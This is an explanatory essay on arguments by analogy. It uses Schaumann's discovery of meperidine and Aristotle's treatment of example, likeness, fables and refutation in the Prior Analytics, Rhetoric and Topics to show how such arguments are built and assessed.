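# Classical accounts of argument by analogy: Aristotle, Hume, Reid, Mill and Keynes

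## How an argument by analogy is built

An argument by analogy starts from the observation that two things are alike in some respects and concludes that they are alike in a further respect. People have argued this way in science, philosophy and law since antiquity. In 1932 the British House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because the bottle had a dead snail in it. Nine years later a court reasoned from the bottle to a lift, and made an engineering firm pay for the careless repair that caused the lift's collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a survey by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives a pattern that fits most such arguments:

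1. S and T are alike in certain known respects.
2. S has a further property, Q.
3. So T has Q as well, or something like it.

S is the *source*, the better-known case, and T is the *target*, the case in question. Q is the *inferred property*. The source and target will also have *known differences*, which the pattern omits and a critic of the argument will want to raise.

Psychologists often use the word "analogy" more narrowly than philosophers, who have mostly counted any resemblance, whether of properties or of relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike, as when people picture electric current as flowing water.

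### From morphine to meperidine

In the early 1930s Otto Schaumann ran the pharmacology laboratory at the Hoechst works of IG Farben, the German chemical combine. The chemist Otto Eisleb was making synthetic substitutes there for atropine, a plant drug that relaxes cramped muscle, and Schaumann routinely tested one of them for toxicity. The compound, now called meperidine in the United States and pethidine elsewhere, was not intended as a painkiller. According to Schaumann's own account, reported in his obituary (Kuhnert-Brandstätter, 1977, *Nachruf auf em. Univ.-Prof. Dr. med. Dr. h. c. Otto Schaumann*), he happened to notice that the tails of the mice had bent into an S, as they do after a dose of morphine. He then pinched the tails hard to see whether the mice still reacted to pain, and found the reaction suppressed.

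The argument by analogy belongs to the moments between noticing the tails and pinching them. This is roughly what Schaumann had to go on:

| | Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Bends a mouse's tail into an S | Bends a mouse's tail into an S |
| Known difference | Comes from the opium poppy | Synthetic, designed to replace atropine |
| Apparent difference | Morphine's chemical structure | A structure with no visible relation to morphine's |
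| Unknown in the target | Dulls the senses | ? |
| Unknown in the target | Causes addiction | ? |
| Inferred property | Relieves pain | Perhaps relieves pain |

The third row differs from the usual account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which dates the tests to 1934, Schaumann was working with compounds structurally similar to morphine, which would have given him a second resemblance to argue from. The historical evidence is against this. In *On pethidine*, Mather and Tucker (2026) describe the drug's structure as not obviously related to morphine and call it an accidental opioid. Kuhnert-Brandstätter's obituary attributes the drug's slow progress into medicine mainly to the lack of any apparent chemical connection. Schaumann found the connection afterwards, and by 1940 he was arguing in print that the two drugs share a chemical skeleton. Each has a carbon atom with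 four carbon neighbours, at the same distance from the molecule's basic nitrogen atom. The third row therefore looked like a difference when he made the inference but became a resemblance a few years later.

The two-column layout comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished the relations across such a table from the relations down it. The first row shows a likeness between two drugs. The morphine column shows a connection within one drug, between bending tails and relieving pain. The argument depends on both relations. If morphine's effect on tails had nothing to do with pain relief, finding the same effect in meperidine would be no reason to expect it to relieve pain.

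In the 1930s nobody knew what the connection was. Walther Straub, who described the tail reaction in 1911, had reported that morphine produces it and that other alkaloids (the large family of plant compounds that includes morphine) do not. The reaction was therefore a good way to identify morphine, but nobody could explain it. Pharmacologists now attribute the tail reaction and the pain relief to different subtypes of opioid receptor, the proteins on nerve cells through which morphine acts, and one effect can occur without the other. When Nery, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Acute Submaximal Running Potentiates the Straub Tail Response to Meperidine*, gave male mice 8 milligrams of meperidine per kilogram of body weight, the mice raised their tails but showed no measurable relief from pain on a hot plate. At 12 milligrams they showed both effects. Schaumann was testing for toxicity,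 so his doses were presumably high enough to produce both.

The inferred property starts out as one of the unknowns. Schaumann picked pain relief, but the same bent tail gave some reason to expect morphine's other properties too. The drug did prove addictive. Mather and Tucker quote a 1944 advertisement promising "little habit-forming tendency", and Schaumann spent some years trying to keep the drug outside the narcotics laws before he conceded the point. It did not cause stupor, at least in mice, which were slightly excited by a dose that abolished pain. Schaumann could not have worked out in advance from the three-line pattern which of morphine's effects the drug would share.

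The pinch settled only whether the drug relieved pain in mice. Inferring that it would also relieve pain in people required a new argument by analogy, with the mouse as source and the patient as target. Tests on rats, rabbits and dogs came before the tests on humans.

### How it differs from deduction and from generalising

In a valid deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Schaumann's reasoning can be rewritten as one: every drug that bends a mouse's tail into an S relieves pain; meperidine bends a mouse's tail into an S; therefore meperidine relieves pain. But this version leaves out morphine, the source in the analogy. Anyone who knew the general premise would not need a source, and Schaumann did not know it.

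In a halfway case, the conclusion of an analogy follows with certainty, but the source is still needed. Suppose that a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what it is worth to a given buyer. Two cars that match on all six must then be worth the same, but one still has to know the first car's price to learn the second's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to Davies and Russell, who call such a premise a determination rule. Using one requires a complete list of the factors on which the inferred property depends, and nobody has such a list for a new drug. Researchers test drugs on animals partly because they expect reactions that they could not predict from theory.

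New information can also weaken an argument by analogy while its premises stay true, which cannot happen to a valid deduction. Schaumann's premises were that his compound and morphine had a similar effect on the tail, and that morphine relieves pain. If he had learned that his compound simply cramped the muscle at the base of the tail, both premises would still have been true, but he would have lost most of his reason to expect pain relief.

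Generalising from many cases also differs from arguing by analogy. A pharmacologist might test forty drugs, find that each one that bends the tail also relieves pain, and conclude that all tail-bending drugs do. Schaumann reasoned from one drug to one other drug. Straub and others had watched morphine act on a great many mice, but this would have added little to his argument, because the mice were repeated evidence of what morphine does to mice, and morphine is still only one tail-bending drug.

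The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because one can always redescribe the inference as a generalisation from morphine to all tail-bending drugs, followed by an application to meperidine. A single case does sometimes support a general statement. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample will state it for the substance. The chemist is entitled to do so by the background knowledge that pure samples of a substance behave alike, and someone arguing by analogy usually lacks such knowledge. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha's 2010 book on analogy, Easwaran observes that analogies typically appear in fields people do not yet understand well enough for more definitive arguments.

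### Probable, or worth investigating

The same analogy can be used to claim that a conclusion has some probability, more than it would have without the resemblance, or only that it deserves investigation. Benjamin Franklin made both claims in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them the colour of its light, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Since pointed objects attract the fluid, he suggested that they probably attract lightning too, and he called for a test with the words "Let the experiment be made."

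The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the morphine case in the second group, as an argument that a conjecture is worth taking seriously. Schaumann's behaviour fits that reading, because he needed only a reason to test for pain relief by pinching a tail, not an estimate of how likely pain relief was.

Whether an idea is probable and whether it is promising are separate questions. The philosopher Rune Nyrup, in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, argues that analogies can give scientists reasons to pursue a theory that do not depend on making it more plausible. Nyrup's preprint *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science* sets the reasoning out as a sum. The total is the value of what one stands to learn if the idea is true, weighted by the chance that it is true, plus the value of what one stands to learn if it is false, weighted by the chance that it is false, minus the cost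 of finding out. Both values depend on how likely the test is to give the right verdict. Raising the idea's probability can therefore lower the total, for instance when a false idea would be easy to expose but a true one very hard to confirm.

Schaumann needed only a pinch to test for a strong painkiller that did not depend on imported opium, so even a remote chance of finding one was worth checking.

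Nyrup's example is the liquid drop model of the atomic nucleus. In 1928–29 George Gamow proposed treating the nucleus as something like a small drop of water held together by surface tension. His calculations of nuclear binding energy were reasonably accurate only for the lighter elements, and by the summer of 1930 he was turning to other work. Other physicists still took up the model. Ernest Rutherford called it imperfect and speculative but interesting, and in 1938–39 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to explain nuclear fission. Nyrup doubts that physicists in 1930 thought the model much more probable than its many possible rivals, and instead credits the analogy with letting them apply a well-understood way of modelling to a new field.

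Bartha disagrees, at least in emphasis. He holds that an argument for taking a hypothesis seriously should first give some reason to think it might be true, and only then weigh costs and benefits. Schaumann's case does not settle the disagreement, because the bent tail made pain relief both more likely and easy to check. The distinction matters for judging any analogy, because a resemblance too weak to make a conclusion probable may still be a good reason to test it.

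### Initial and conditional probability

Expressing the first kind of claim in numbers requires two notions. The *initial probability* of a statement is its probability before a particular piece of evidence is considered. Its *conditional probability* on that evidence is its probability given that the evidence is true.

Imagine a cupboard with 100 untested compounds, of which 5 relieve pain. Pick one at random, and the initial probability that it relieves pain is 5 in 100, or 5%. Now suppose that 4 of the 5 painkillers bend a mouse's tail, and that 6 of the other 95 compounds bend it too, for unrelated reasons. The compound you picked bends the tail. You must be holding one of 10 compounds, and 4 of those relieve pain, so the conditional probability is 40%. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given":

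P(relief | tail) = P(relief and tail) / P(tail) = 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40

The evidence has multiplied the probability of pain relief by eight, but relief is still less likely than not. That 40% is easy to confuse with the 80% of painkillers that bend the tail, which is the probability of the evidence given the conclusion and doesn't account for the 6 false alarms. If Straub had been right that only morphine-like drugs bend the tail, and if all such drugs relieved pain, there would be no false alarms and the 40% would become 100%. The result also depends on the initial probability of pain relief. If the cupboard had contained no painkillers, that probability would have stayed at zero however many tails went up.

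People who argue by analogy rarely know the relevant frequencies. Schaumann didn't know how many untested compounds were painkillers or the rate of false alarms, though the tails were at least a new observation. Franklin's case is more awkward, because he presumably knew all twelve resemblances before he wrote them down, and listing facts one already knows adds no evidence. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies help to set the initial probability that later experiments will raise or lower. This gives analogies a role in the calculation but leaves open how large an initial probability a given resemblance justifies.

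### Five authors and their questions

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle examined arguments from similar cases in the *Prior Analytics*, the *Topics* and the *Rhetoric*, asking what form they have and how a speaker or debater can use them to win assent. David Hume asked what our reasoning from experience rests on in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In the posthumous *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), he asked whether such reasoning can support conclusions about a maker of the world. Thomas Reid asked in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) how to study the mind without being misled by comparisons with bodies. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), John Stuart Mill sought to set out what his subtitle calls the principles of evidence and the methods of scientific investigation. According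 to Robert (2010), John Maynard Keynes aimed in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) to give probability a logical basis and induction a new foundation.

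## Aristotle's argument from example: its logical steps

Aristotle calls an argument from one or more known cases to a new one *paradeigma*, or "example". He thought of it mainly as a tool for public speakers, but he also examines its logic in *Prior Analytics* II.24. There he compares it with the syllogism, a deduction that connects two terms through a third, and finds that an argument from example needs a fourth term.

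Suppose a speaker wants to show the Athenians that making war on Thebes would be an evil. The speaker reminds them of the war that Thebes had fought against Phocis, its neighbour in central Greece, which had turned out badly for the Thebans. Aristotle gives each element a letter:

| Letter | Aristotle's term | Part in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | Evil | Inferred property |
| B | Making war on neighbours | Resemblance |
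| C | Athens against Thebes | Target |
| D | Thebes against Phocis | Source |

Thebes appears in both wars, but on different sides of the comparison. The warning applies to Athens because Athens would now be making war on a neighbour, as Thebes did then. With the letters in place, the argument runs:

1. The war of Thebes against Phocis was an evil (D is A).
2. It was a war against neighbours (D is B).
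3. So war against neighbours is an evil (B is A).
4. A war of Athens against Thebes would be a war against neighbours (C is B).
5. So it would be an evil (C is A).

### Where the risk lies

Line 5 follows deductively from lines 3 and 4: all B are A, all C are B, so all C are A.

The step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is not valid. One disastrous war against a neighbour shows only that some wars against neighbours are disastrous, and the Athenian war might not be one of them. Weakening line 3 to "most wars against neighbours are an evil" would make the conclusion only probable, and a single war doesn't establish "most" either.

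Aristotle's wording is suitably cautious. Troster (2024) points out in an annotated translation, *Aristóteles, Primeiros Analíticos II, 23-27*, that Aristotle writes of necessity when he analyses induction in the previous chapter but uses no such word about the example. The Greek word for what the Phocian war provides for line 3 is *pistis*, which translators have rendered as anything from "belief" to "certainty".

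Aristotle also does not explain why B should be the feature that matters. The war against Phocis was a war against neighbours, but it was also between Greeks and against a particular enemy with its own resources. Any of these might explain why it went badly. He requires the source to have A and both cases to have B, but he does not require B to be the reason for A. In Hesse's two-column table, he states the relation across the columns and assumes the relation down the source column. Later logicians have not filled this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference.

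### Two contrasts with induction

Aristotle says that the example differs from induction because it does not draw on all the particular cases and because it goes on to apply the general statement to a new one. His illustration of induction, given just before in II.23, starts from the premises that men, horses and mules live long and that they have no bile. If they are also the only animals without bile, then all animals without bile live long. The zoology is wrong, but the reasoning is valid because the list of cases is taken to be complete. The induction ends with this general statement.

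The two contrasts are connected, although Aristotle doesn't say so. An argument that reaches a new case cannot have drawn on all the cases. A complete list of wars against neighbours would have to include the war of Athens against Thebes. The speaker would then have to know how that war turned out before drawing the general conclusion, and there would be nothing left to argue about.

The contrast between "all" and "not all" is less firm than II.24 suggests. In the *Topics*, Aristotle illustrates induction with just two cases. He reasons that the best pilot is the one who knows the job, and so is the best charioteer, so in general the person who knows a job is the best at it. The classicist Üstünel Keyinci (2014), in *Aristoteles’in Paradeigma Anlayışı ve Cicero’nun Retorikteki Kullanımına Etkisi*, reports that W. D. Ross, an editor of the *Analytics*, found complete induction in only one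 passage of Aristotle, the one about bile. Troster denies that even this passage contains it. In *Rhetoric* I.2, Aristotle says that proof from many similar cases is induction in dialectic, the art of arguing by question and answer, and example in rhetoric. On this broader notion, lines 1 to 3 are an ordinary induction from an incomplete list, here a list of one, though Aristotle adds that several similar cases could support line 3 in the same way. The example still differs from induction in that it goes on to a new case.

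### From part to part

Aristotle sums up the example in II.24 as reasoning "from part to part". A part is a particular case, and a whole is the class to which it belongs. Induction goes from parts to a whole, and deduction from a whole to a part. Aristotle has just analysed the example as passing through a statement about a whole class of wars, but his description makes sense if it refers to where the argument starts and ends. The speaker starts with one war and wants a conclusion about another, and uses the general statement about wars against neighbours only as a step between them. Üstünel Keyinci suggests that Aristotle, knowing that a few cases cannot properly establish a general conclusion, may also have worded his description to avoid promising one.

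Since 1968 scholars have argued over whether the general statement is a real step. Aristotle's descriptions differ. In *Rhetoric* II.25, as in the *Prior Analytics*, the speaker first goes by induction from one or more similar cases to a general proposition, and then deduces a particular conclusion. In *Rhetoric* I.2, however, Aristotle describes the relation as "part to part, or like to like", between two things of the same order, one of which is more familiar.

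Gerard Hauser took "part to part" literally. Moore (2016) explains in *The Psychagogic Work of Examples in Plato's Statesman* that Hauser held that the listener makes an "unmediated inference", recognising the likeness between the cases without stating the principle behind it. William Benoit replied in 1987 that the argument contains a "mediating generalization".

Üstünel Keyinci sets out the textual grounds on each side. Hauser points out that Aristotle insists on "part to part" even after working through the war example. He also appeals to Aristotle's views on thought and memory, in which the mind groups like with like, and to the two roles Aristotle gives induction. In the *Prior Analytics* it supports a general premise, and in the *Posterior Analytics* it is used to discover first principles from experience. Hauser thinks the two descriptions of the example reflect these two roles. He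 grants that a general rule logically connects the cases, but denies that Aristotle saw formal validity as the essence of rhetorical argument.

Benoit relies on the same chapter of the *Prior Analytics*, where Aristotle writes that we "must assume" that fighting neighbours is an evil and arranges the terms as a syllogism. Aristotle also gives a general statement that covers all his cases in *Rhetoric* I.2. Benoit concludes that "part to part" is shorthand for going from part to whole and then from whole to part, and that a speaker may leave the middle step unspoken.

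William Grimaldi, quoted in Stefańczyk (2021), *Jakim rodzajem wnioskowania jest według Arystotelesa argumentacja przez przykład (paradeigma)?*, argued that the mind must already have reached something general before it can see that an example is apt. That is true of B, because nobody can see the two wars as alike in this respect without the notion of a war against neighbours. Hauser accepts that the listener is aware of the class to which both wars belong. But having the notion of B is different from believing that B is A. A listener might remember Phocis, notice that Thebes is a neighbour too, and become alarmed without having any opinion about wars against neighbours in general.

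Hauser's reading plausibly describes that listener, but Benoit's better describes the argument in II.24, because Aristotle says outright that we must assume line 3. Aristotle also recognises a separate argument from likeness, which goes from like to like without stating a general rule. If the argument from example had no general rule either, the two would be hard to tell apart.

Several more recent readers accept both steps. Üstünel Keyinci concludes that the generalisation belongs to the nature of the example even when the speaker omits it, but also reports Jürgen Sprute's view that the inductive part is what matters and the deduction stays in the background. Stefańczyk finds that neither the war example nor the one in *Rhetoric* I.2 goes directly from part to part, and analyses both as an incomplete induction followed by a deduction. But he still lists analogy as a third kind of inference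 in Aristotle, beside deduction and induction, because it returns to a particular case. Zaitseva (Зайцева, 2019), in *Загадка парадеигмы*, also proposes that the example is an independent kind of plausible reasoning. The classification depends partly on the meaning of "induction", since anyone who reserves the word for complete lists must put the example in a class of its own, even if they agree with Benoit about its steps.

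### Dionysius and his bodyguard

Benoit's evidence from *Rhetoric* I.2 is weaker than it looks. In Aristotle's example there, Dionysius, the future tyrant of Syracuse, must be aiming at tyranny because he is asking for a bodyguard. Peisistratus at Athens and Theagenes at Megara had both asked for one before him, and both made themselves tyrants once they got it.

In W. Rhys Roberts's English translation, the general statement that covers these cases is that anyone who requests a bodyguard is plotting to become a despot. A deduction about Dionysius needs that premise. But the statement in the Greek, which Stefańczyk prints, is the converse, that a man who is scheming to become a tyrant asks for a bodyguard. Nothing about Dionysius's intentions follows from that, because people might ask for bodyguards for other reasons. Aristotle makes the same point a little earlier in the chapter, when he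 remarks that a man may breathe hard without having a fever. Üstünel Keyinci's reconstruction of the argument has the Greek version as the result of the induction and the reversed version as the premise of the deduction, without justifying the reversal.

The choice of cases makes the problem worse. Peisistratus and Theagenes are on the list because they became tyrants, so the list can show that tyrants ask for bodyguards. To show that people who ask for bodyguards are would-be tyrants, the speaker would also have to look for people who got a bodyguard and did not seize power. Skipping that search is the same mistake as confusing the 80% with the 40% in the cupboard of compounds.

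The general statement in *Rhetoric* I.2 may therefore only describe what the cases have in common, without serving as a premise. Scholars also disagree about whether Aristotle had the syllogism in mind here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Solmsen, Burnyeat and Allen think that I.2 and II.25 use the theory of the *Analytics* because both passages refer to it, but Rapp objects to this inference. If Rapp is right, it is risky to read the four terms of the war example back into the story of the tyrants, and Benoit's case rests mainly on the *Prior Analytics* and the plain description of two steps in *Rhetoric* II.25.

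### An unstated premise

A different reading treats the argument as a deduction from the start. The speaker assumes the unstated premise that war against neighbours is an evil and applies it to Thebes. Aristotle does allow speakers to omit premises. He observes in the *Rhetoric* that to show Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for its prize, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown.

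This makes the argument about Thebes valid, but the argument now depends entirely on the unstated premise. It no longer needs the war against Phocis, just as Schaumann's reasoning no longer needed morphine once it was recast as a deduction. The premise is also harder to believe than the conclusion, because a single successful war against a neighbour would refute the claim that all such wars are evils but leave open whether Athens should attack Thebes. *Arguments By Analogy (And What We Can Learn About Them From Aristotle)* (2014) recounts that the philosopher Trudy Govier, drawing on Stephen Barker, has raised both objections to adding universal premises to analogies.

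The comparison with Dorieus doesn't help either. A speaker can omit the Olympic premise because the audience already believes it. If the Athenians already believed that war against neighbours is always an evil, the speaker could have left out Phocis. But Aristotle treats this premise as needing evidence, and he offers the Phocian war as that evidence.

Bruce Waller has defended the deductive reading for another sort of analogy, in which the source can be imaginary. Judith Jarvis Thomson, for instance, imagined a violinist who can survive only while connected to another person's body, and used the case to argue that a woman pregnant from rape has no duty to continue the pregnancy. Waller thinks that such a case leads people to recognise a principle they already hold, and that consistency then commits them to the conclusion. Govier replies that people would not have to think so hard if the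 principle were already implicit in the argument. Even if Waller is right about ethics, his defence does not suit the war example, because the Athenians cannot find out how wars turn out by examining their own principles. Fábio Perin Shecaira, who defends a modified version of Waller's analysis, concedes that it contains two inferences and that only one of them is deductive, and the same is true of Aristotle's analysis.

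A defender of the unstated premise could narrow it to a claim that hardly anyone would deny, that any war resembling the Phocian war in every respect that matters will turn out badly. Line 4 would then have to state that the Athenian war resembles the Phocian war in all those respects. *Arguments By Analogy (And What We Can Learn About Them From Aristotle)* treats placing the target under the rule as a separate inference, which most reconstructions overlook. In Aristotle's version, nobody needs to infer that the Athenian war falls under the rule, since Athens and Thebes are obviously neighbours, and he lists this among the things one must know beforehand. With the narrowed premise, showing that the war falls under the rule becomes the hardest part of the argument, and the speaker can do it only by comparing the two wars in detail.

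## Aristotle on choosing and refuting examples

Aristotle classifies public speeches partly by what the audience has to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a jury judges whether something happened and whether it was just, while an assembly judges whether a future course of action would help or harm the city. Since an assembly can't observe the future, a speaker there does well to point to a similar case whose outcome everyone knows.

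In Aristotle's example of Dionysius, the audience knows that Peisistratus and Theagenes became tyrants, but about Dionysius it knows only that he is asking for a bodyguard. His reason is what "we do not yet know", in J. H. Freese's translation. The inferred property is therefore an intention, and the citizens have to judge it before he acts on it, because by then he will have the guard.

The speaker can infer what Peisistratus intended only from what he did later. The same two precedents could therefore support the conclusion that Dionysius wants to be a tyrant or the conclusion that he will become one if the city grants his request. Aristotle draws the first, but citizens voting on the request have at least as much reason to care about the second. A case that refutes one may not refute the other.

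### Past events, comparisons and fables

In *Rhetoric* II.20, Aristotle divides examples into past events and inventions, and inventions into comparisons and fables. He illustrates the use of past events with an argument that the Greeks must not let the Persian king seize Egypt. Darius and Xerxes each crossed to Greece only after seizing Egypt, so the present king will cross too if he seizes it.

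The two invasions give the Greeks two possible reasons to keep the king out of Egypt: taking Egypt may lead to an invasion, or a Persian king may be unable to invade without it. The second reason holds even if he might take Egypt and then stay at home. Aristotle's speaker gives only the first, bolder reason, predicting that the king will invade if he takes Egypt. The king was probably Artaxerxes III, who reconquered Egypt in the late 340s BC but never invaded Greece.

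Aristotle takes his example of a comparison from Socrates, who argued that choosing public officials by lot is like drawing lots to decide which athletes will compete or which sailor will steer the ship. The argument doesn't require that any crew has ever done this, because listeners can see that it would be foolish. The speaker asks them to judge the choice of officials in the same way. *Arguments By Analogy (And What We Can Learn About Them From Aristotle)* matches such comparisons with what Govier calls a priori analogies, such as Thomson's violinist, and matches past events with her inductive analogies, where the facts about the source matter. A defender of choosing officials by lot would accept the point about ships but reply that steering takes a rare skill and most public offices do not.

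The fable also concerns a bodyguard. The people of Himera had made Phalaris dictator and were about to give him a guard when the poet Stesichorus told them about a horse that wanted revenge on a stag for spoiling its pasture. A man offered to help if the horse would take a bridle and let him mount. The horse agreed, and became the man's slave. Stesichorus told the people that they had already taken the bridle by making Phalaris dictator, and that they would be letting him mount if they gave him a guard.

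Stesichorus's fable suggests how a guard leads to tyranny, which the list of Peisistratus and Theagenes does not. A city can no longer remove a ruler with armed men around him, just as the horse can no longer throw off its rider. This danger doesn't depend on what Phalaris intended when he asked for a guard. But the fable isn't evidence about dictators, since Stesichorus could make the story end as he liked.

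Aristotle thinks fables suit popular audiences and are easier to find than real parallels, because the speaker can make them up. For deliberation he still prefers past events, because he thinks the future mostly resembles the past. He gives no argument for this premise, but it explains his preference, since a past event, unlike an invented one, can be evidence of what people tend to do. Aristotle reports that Aesop defended a politician on trial for his life with a fable about a fox that would not let a hedgehog remove its fleas, because these were already full and hungrier ones would replace them. Aesop said that the politician was already rich and that poorer successors would steal more, but an opponent could have invented a fable for the other side.

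### Before or after other arguments

Speakers often have deductive arguments too, which Aristotle calls enthymemes, and he advises putting examples after them. Examples that come first look like an induction, which he thinks seldom suits a speech, and the speaker will need many of them. One good example is enough at the end, where it works like a witness. A speaker with no enthymemes has to rely on examples alone, which, according to a note in Freese's edition, persuade without really demonstrating anything.

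Two precedents are the same evidence in either order, so the advice looks odd as logic. It makes more sense if the number of examples a speaker needs depends on what else supports the conclusion. Someone who has already explained how an armed guard puts a ruler beyond the citizens' reach can mention Peisistratus to show that this really happens. A speaker who opens with Peisistratus relies on one man's career alone to support a general statement.

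This dislike of induction seems at odds with the *Topics*, where Aristotle recommends induction for arguing with the crowd and deduction for arguing with trained debaters. Perhaps the setting explains the difference. A questioner in a debate can get agreement on one case at a time, but a speaker has to hold an assembly's attention through the whole list.

### What one contrary case does

In *Rhetoric* II.25, Aristotle says that one refutes an argument from example in the same way as an argument from what usually happens, which he illustrates with a trial. The accuser argues that the defendant probably committed the crime. The defendant replies that things do not always happen that way, and the judges conclude either that the charge is improbable or that it is not for them to decide. Aristotle calls this a fallacy, because the defendant has shown only that the charge is not necessarily true,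 while the accuser claimed that it was probable. Judges must consider what is likely as well as what must be true, so a proper reply would show that something else happens more often.

Suppose a Syracusan recalls a leader in another city who asked for a guard, got it and never became a tyrant. This example refutes the claim that a guard always leads to tyranny. Whether it also refutes the claim that everyone who asks for a guard wants to be a tyrant depends on why he did not become one. If his guards deserted him on the night of the coup, he wanted tyranny as much as Peisistratus did, and the example does not refute the second claim.

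If one leader asked for a guard without aiming at tyranny, the deduction about Dionysius loses its general premise. Aristotle says that a single contrary fact is enough for this, even when more examples support the premise. But it does not follow that Dionysius is harmless, or even probably harmless. The speaker can still claim that most leaders who ask for a guard are after tyranny, since one exception is compatible with that.

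Showing that the charge is improbable would require counting the leaders who had asked for a guard. If the Syracusans could list twenty, and only Peisistratus and Theagenes had wanted tyranny, the proportion of would-be tyrants would be one in ten. That might still be enough reason to refuse the request, since a tyranny is hard to undo. With only the three leaders, a proportion of two in three means very little, because the speaker picked the first two for having become tyrants. The third leader comes from a group that the speaker never examined. His case is a reason to look for more like him, but it doesn't show how many there are.

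When most of the examples favour the opponent, Aristotle advises arguing that the present case is dissimilar, or that its circumstances differ in some way. This is easy, because any two cases differ somehow. A supporter of Dionysius might say that he has enemies and needs protection, but this would not distinguish him from Peisistratus, who gave the same reason. According to Herodotus, Peisistratus wounded himself and his mules, drove into the marketplace and told the Athenians that his enemies had attacked him. It would be more useful to show that Dionysius's guards answered to the city's magistrates, who could dismiss them, since that would affect what he could do with them. Aristotle does not say in this chapter that the difference has to matter in this way.

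The *Topics* has stricter rules, written for debates in which one person asks questions and the other answers yes or no. A respondent who rejects a general statement after granting many cases of it must be ready to give an exception, and Aristotle calls it bad temper to reject the statement without either an exception or a counter-argument. The respondent normally may not use the disputed case as the exception. Dionysius's friends could not answer that the rule fails for Dionysius, since that is the point at issue.

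The questioner can also respond to an exception by excluding it and keeping the rest of the rule. Aristotle's example is the claim that anyone who has lost their knowledge of a thing has forgotten it. Someone objects that knowledge can also be lost because the thing has changed, so the questioner restricts the claim to things that have stayed the same. If the harmless leader's guards took their orders from the magistrates, the speaker in Syracuse could likewise restrict the rule to leaders who want guards under their own command. The exception would then have improved the argument by showing that it matters who commands the guards, and the Syracusans would have to ask who would command Dionysius's men.

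### Arguing from like to like

In *Topics* VIII.1, Aristotle describes the argument from likeness, which avoids stating a generalization that an opponent could attack. For example, a questioner may want the respondent to agree that the same sense perceives both members of a pair of contraries, as sight perceives black and white. The questioner points out that the same knowledge covers both contraries, as medicine covers health and disease, and argues that perception works the same way.

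The general statement that covers both knowledge and perception would be something like "any faculty that grasps one contrary grasps the other". A respondent asked to grant that statement would look for exceptions, but may well agree if asked only whether perception is like knowledge in this respect. Aristotle recommends this method because it is persuasive and because the general statement is harder to notice. He distinguishes it from induction, in which the questioner gets the respondent to grant the general statement. He is not entirely consistent about this, since in VIII.8 he names likeness alongside induction as a way of securing general statements.

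In his account of the *Topics*, the historian George Grote lists the method among the questioner's concealment tactics, which fits Aristotle's advice. Concealing a general statement makes it harder to attack, but the conclusion may still be false if perception and knowledge deal with contraries differently.

A respondent can still deny the likeness. *Topics* I.17 describes two kinds. Things of different kinds can stand in the same relation, which Aristotle writes as "A:B = C:D". For example, knowledge stands to what is known as sensation stands to what is sensed. Things of the same kind, such as a man, a horse and a dog, are alike in so far as they share an identical attribute. By this definition every shared attribute makes things somewhat more alike, but it doesn't follow that each one is a reason to expect another.

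Aristotle at first relies on agreement to extend a conclusion from one case to similar cases. According to I.18, people generally accept that what is true of one of several similar things is true of the rest. A debater can therefore get the respondent to agree in advance that what holds for one case holds for all, and then prove the easiest one. In II.3, for example, someone who wants to prove that every soul is immortal by proving it of the human soul must first secure agreement that if any soul is immortal, all are. Aristotle adds that a debater should do this only when he has no single reason that covers all the cases. A geometer has such a reason for triangles, and can prove for all of them together that their angles add up to two right angles.

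### Why the sea is salt

When Aristotle uses a likeness to explain something in nature, he looks for a single reason that accounts for both things. Empedocles had called the sea the sweat of the earth. In *Meteorology* II.3, Aristotle answers that this may do for a poem but explains nothing, because it leaves unexplained why sweat is salty when the water people drink is not. He also objects to the comparison taken literally, asking why the earth does not sweat now when it dries, if it sweated while it was first drying out.

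Aristotle agrees that the sea and sweat are alike in being salt, but he explains the likeness differently. Sweat and urine are salt, he argues, because they carry off matter that the body has failed to digest, and he points to the salt that settles in chamber pots. Fire also leaves a residue, ash, and water strained through it turns bitter. He then claims that everything in the world that grows or comes about naturally leaves an earthy residue of this sort. In his account, a dry vapour carries this residue up from the land and mixes with the moist vapour that forms clouds. The residue then comes down in the rain and makes the sea salt.

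The historian of ancient science G. E. R. Lloyd observed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that Aristotle typically justifies arguments from likeness this way, by stating a causal principle that governs both things. The encyclopedia conjectures that, for Aristotle, the important resemblances are those that enter into such principles. The sea example supports this. Ashes look nothing like sweat, but they help the argument because they too are what heat leaves behind. Empedocles's comparison of the earth to a sweating body is more striking, but Aristotle rejects it. Differences should be judged by the same standard. The difference in temperature between the cold sea and warm sweat matters only if it affects how the residue gets into the water.

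In the bodyguard case, the corresponding principle might be that armed men who obey one leader let him overrule everyone else. It would then matter who pays and commands the guards, and how many guards there are compared with the citizens who could resist them. Other similarities between the two men, such as being popular or coming from old families, would matter only if they helped explain how the men took power.

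Stating the principle also brings back the general rule that the argument from likeness was meant to avoid, and anyone can now look for exceptions to it. Aristotle still needs the principle because he already knows that the sea is salty and is inferring why. Similar effects can have different causes, just as people can ask for a bodyguard for different reasons.

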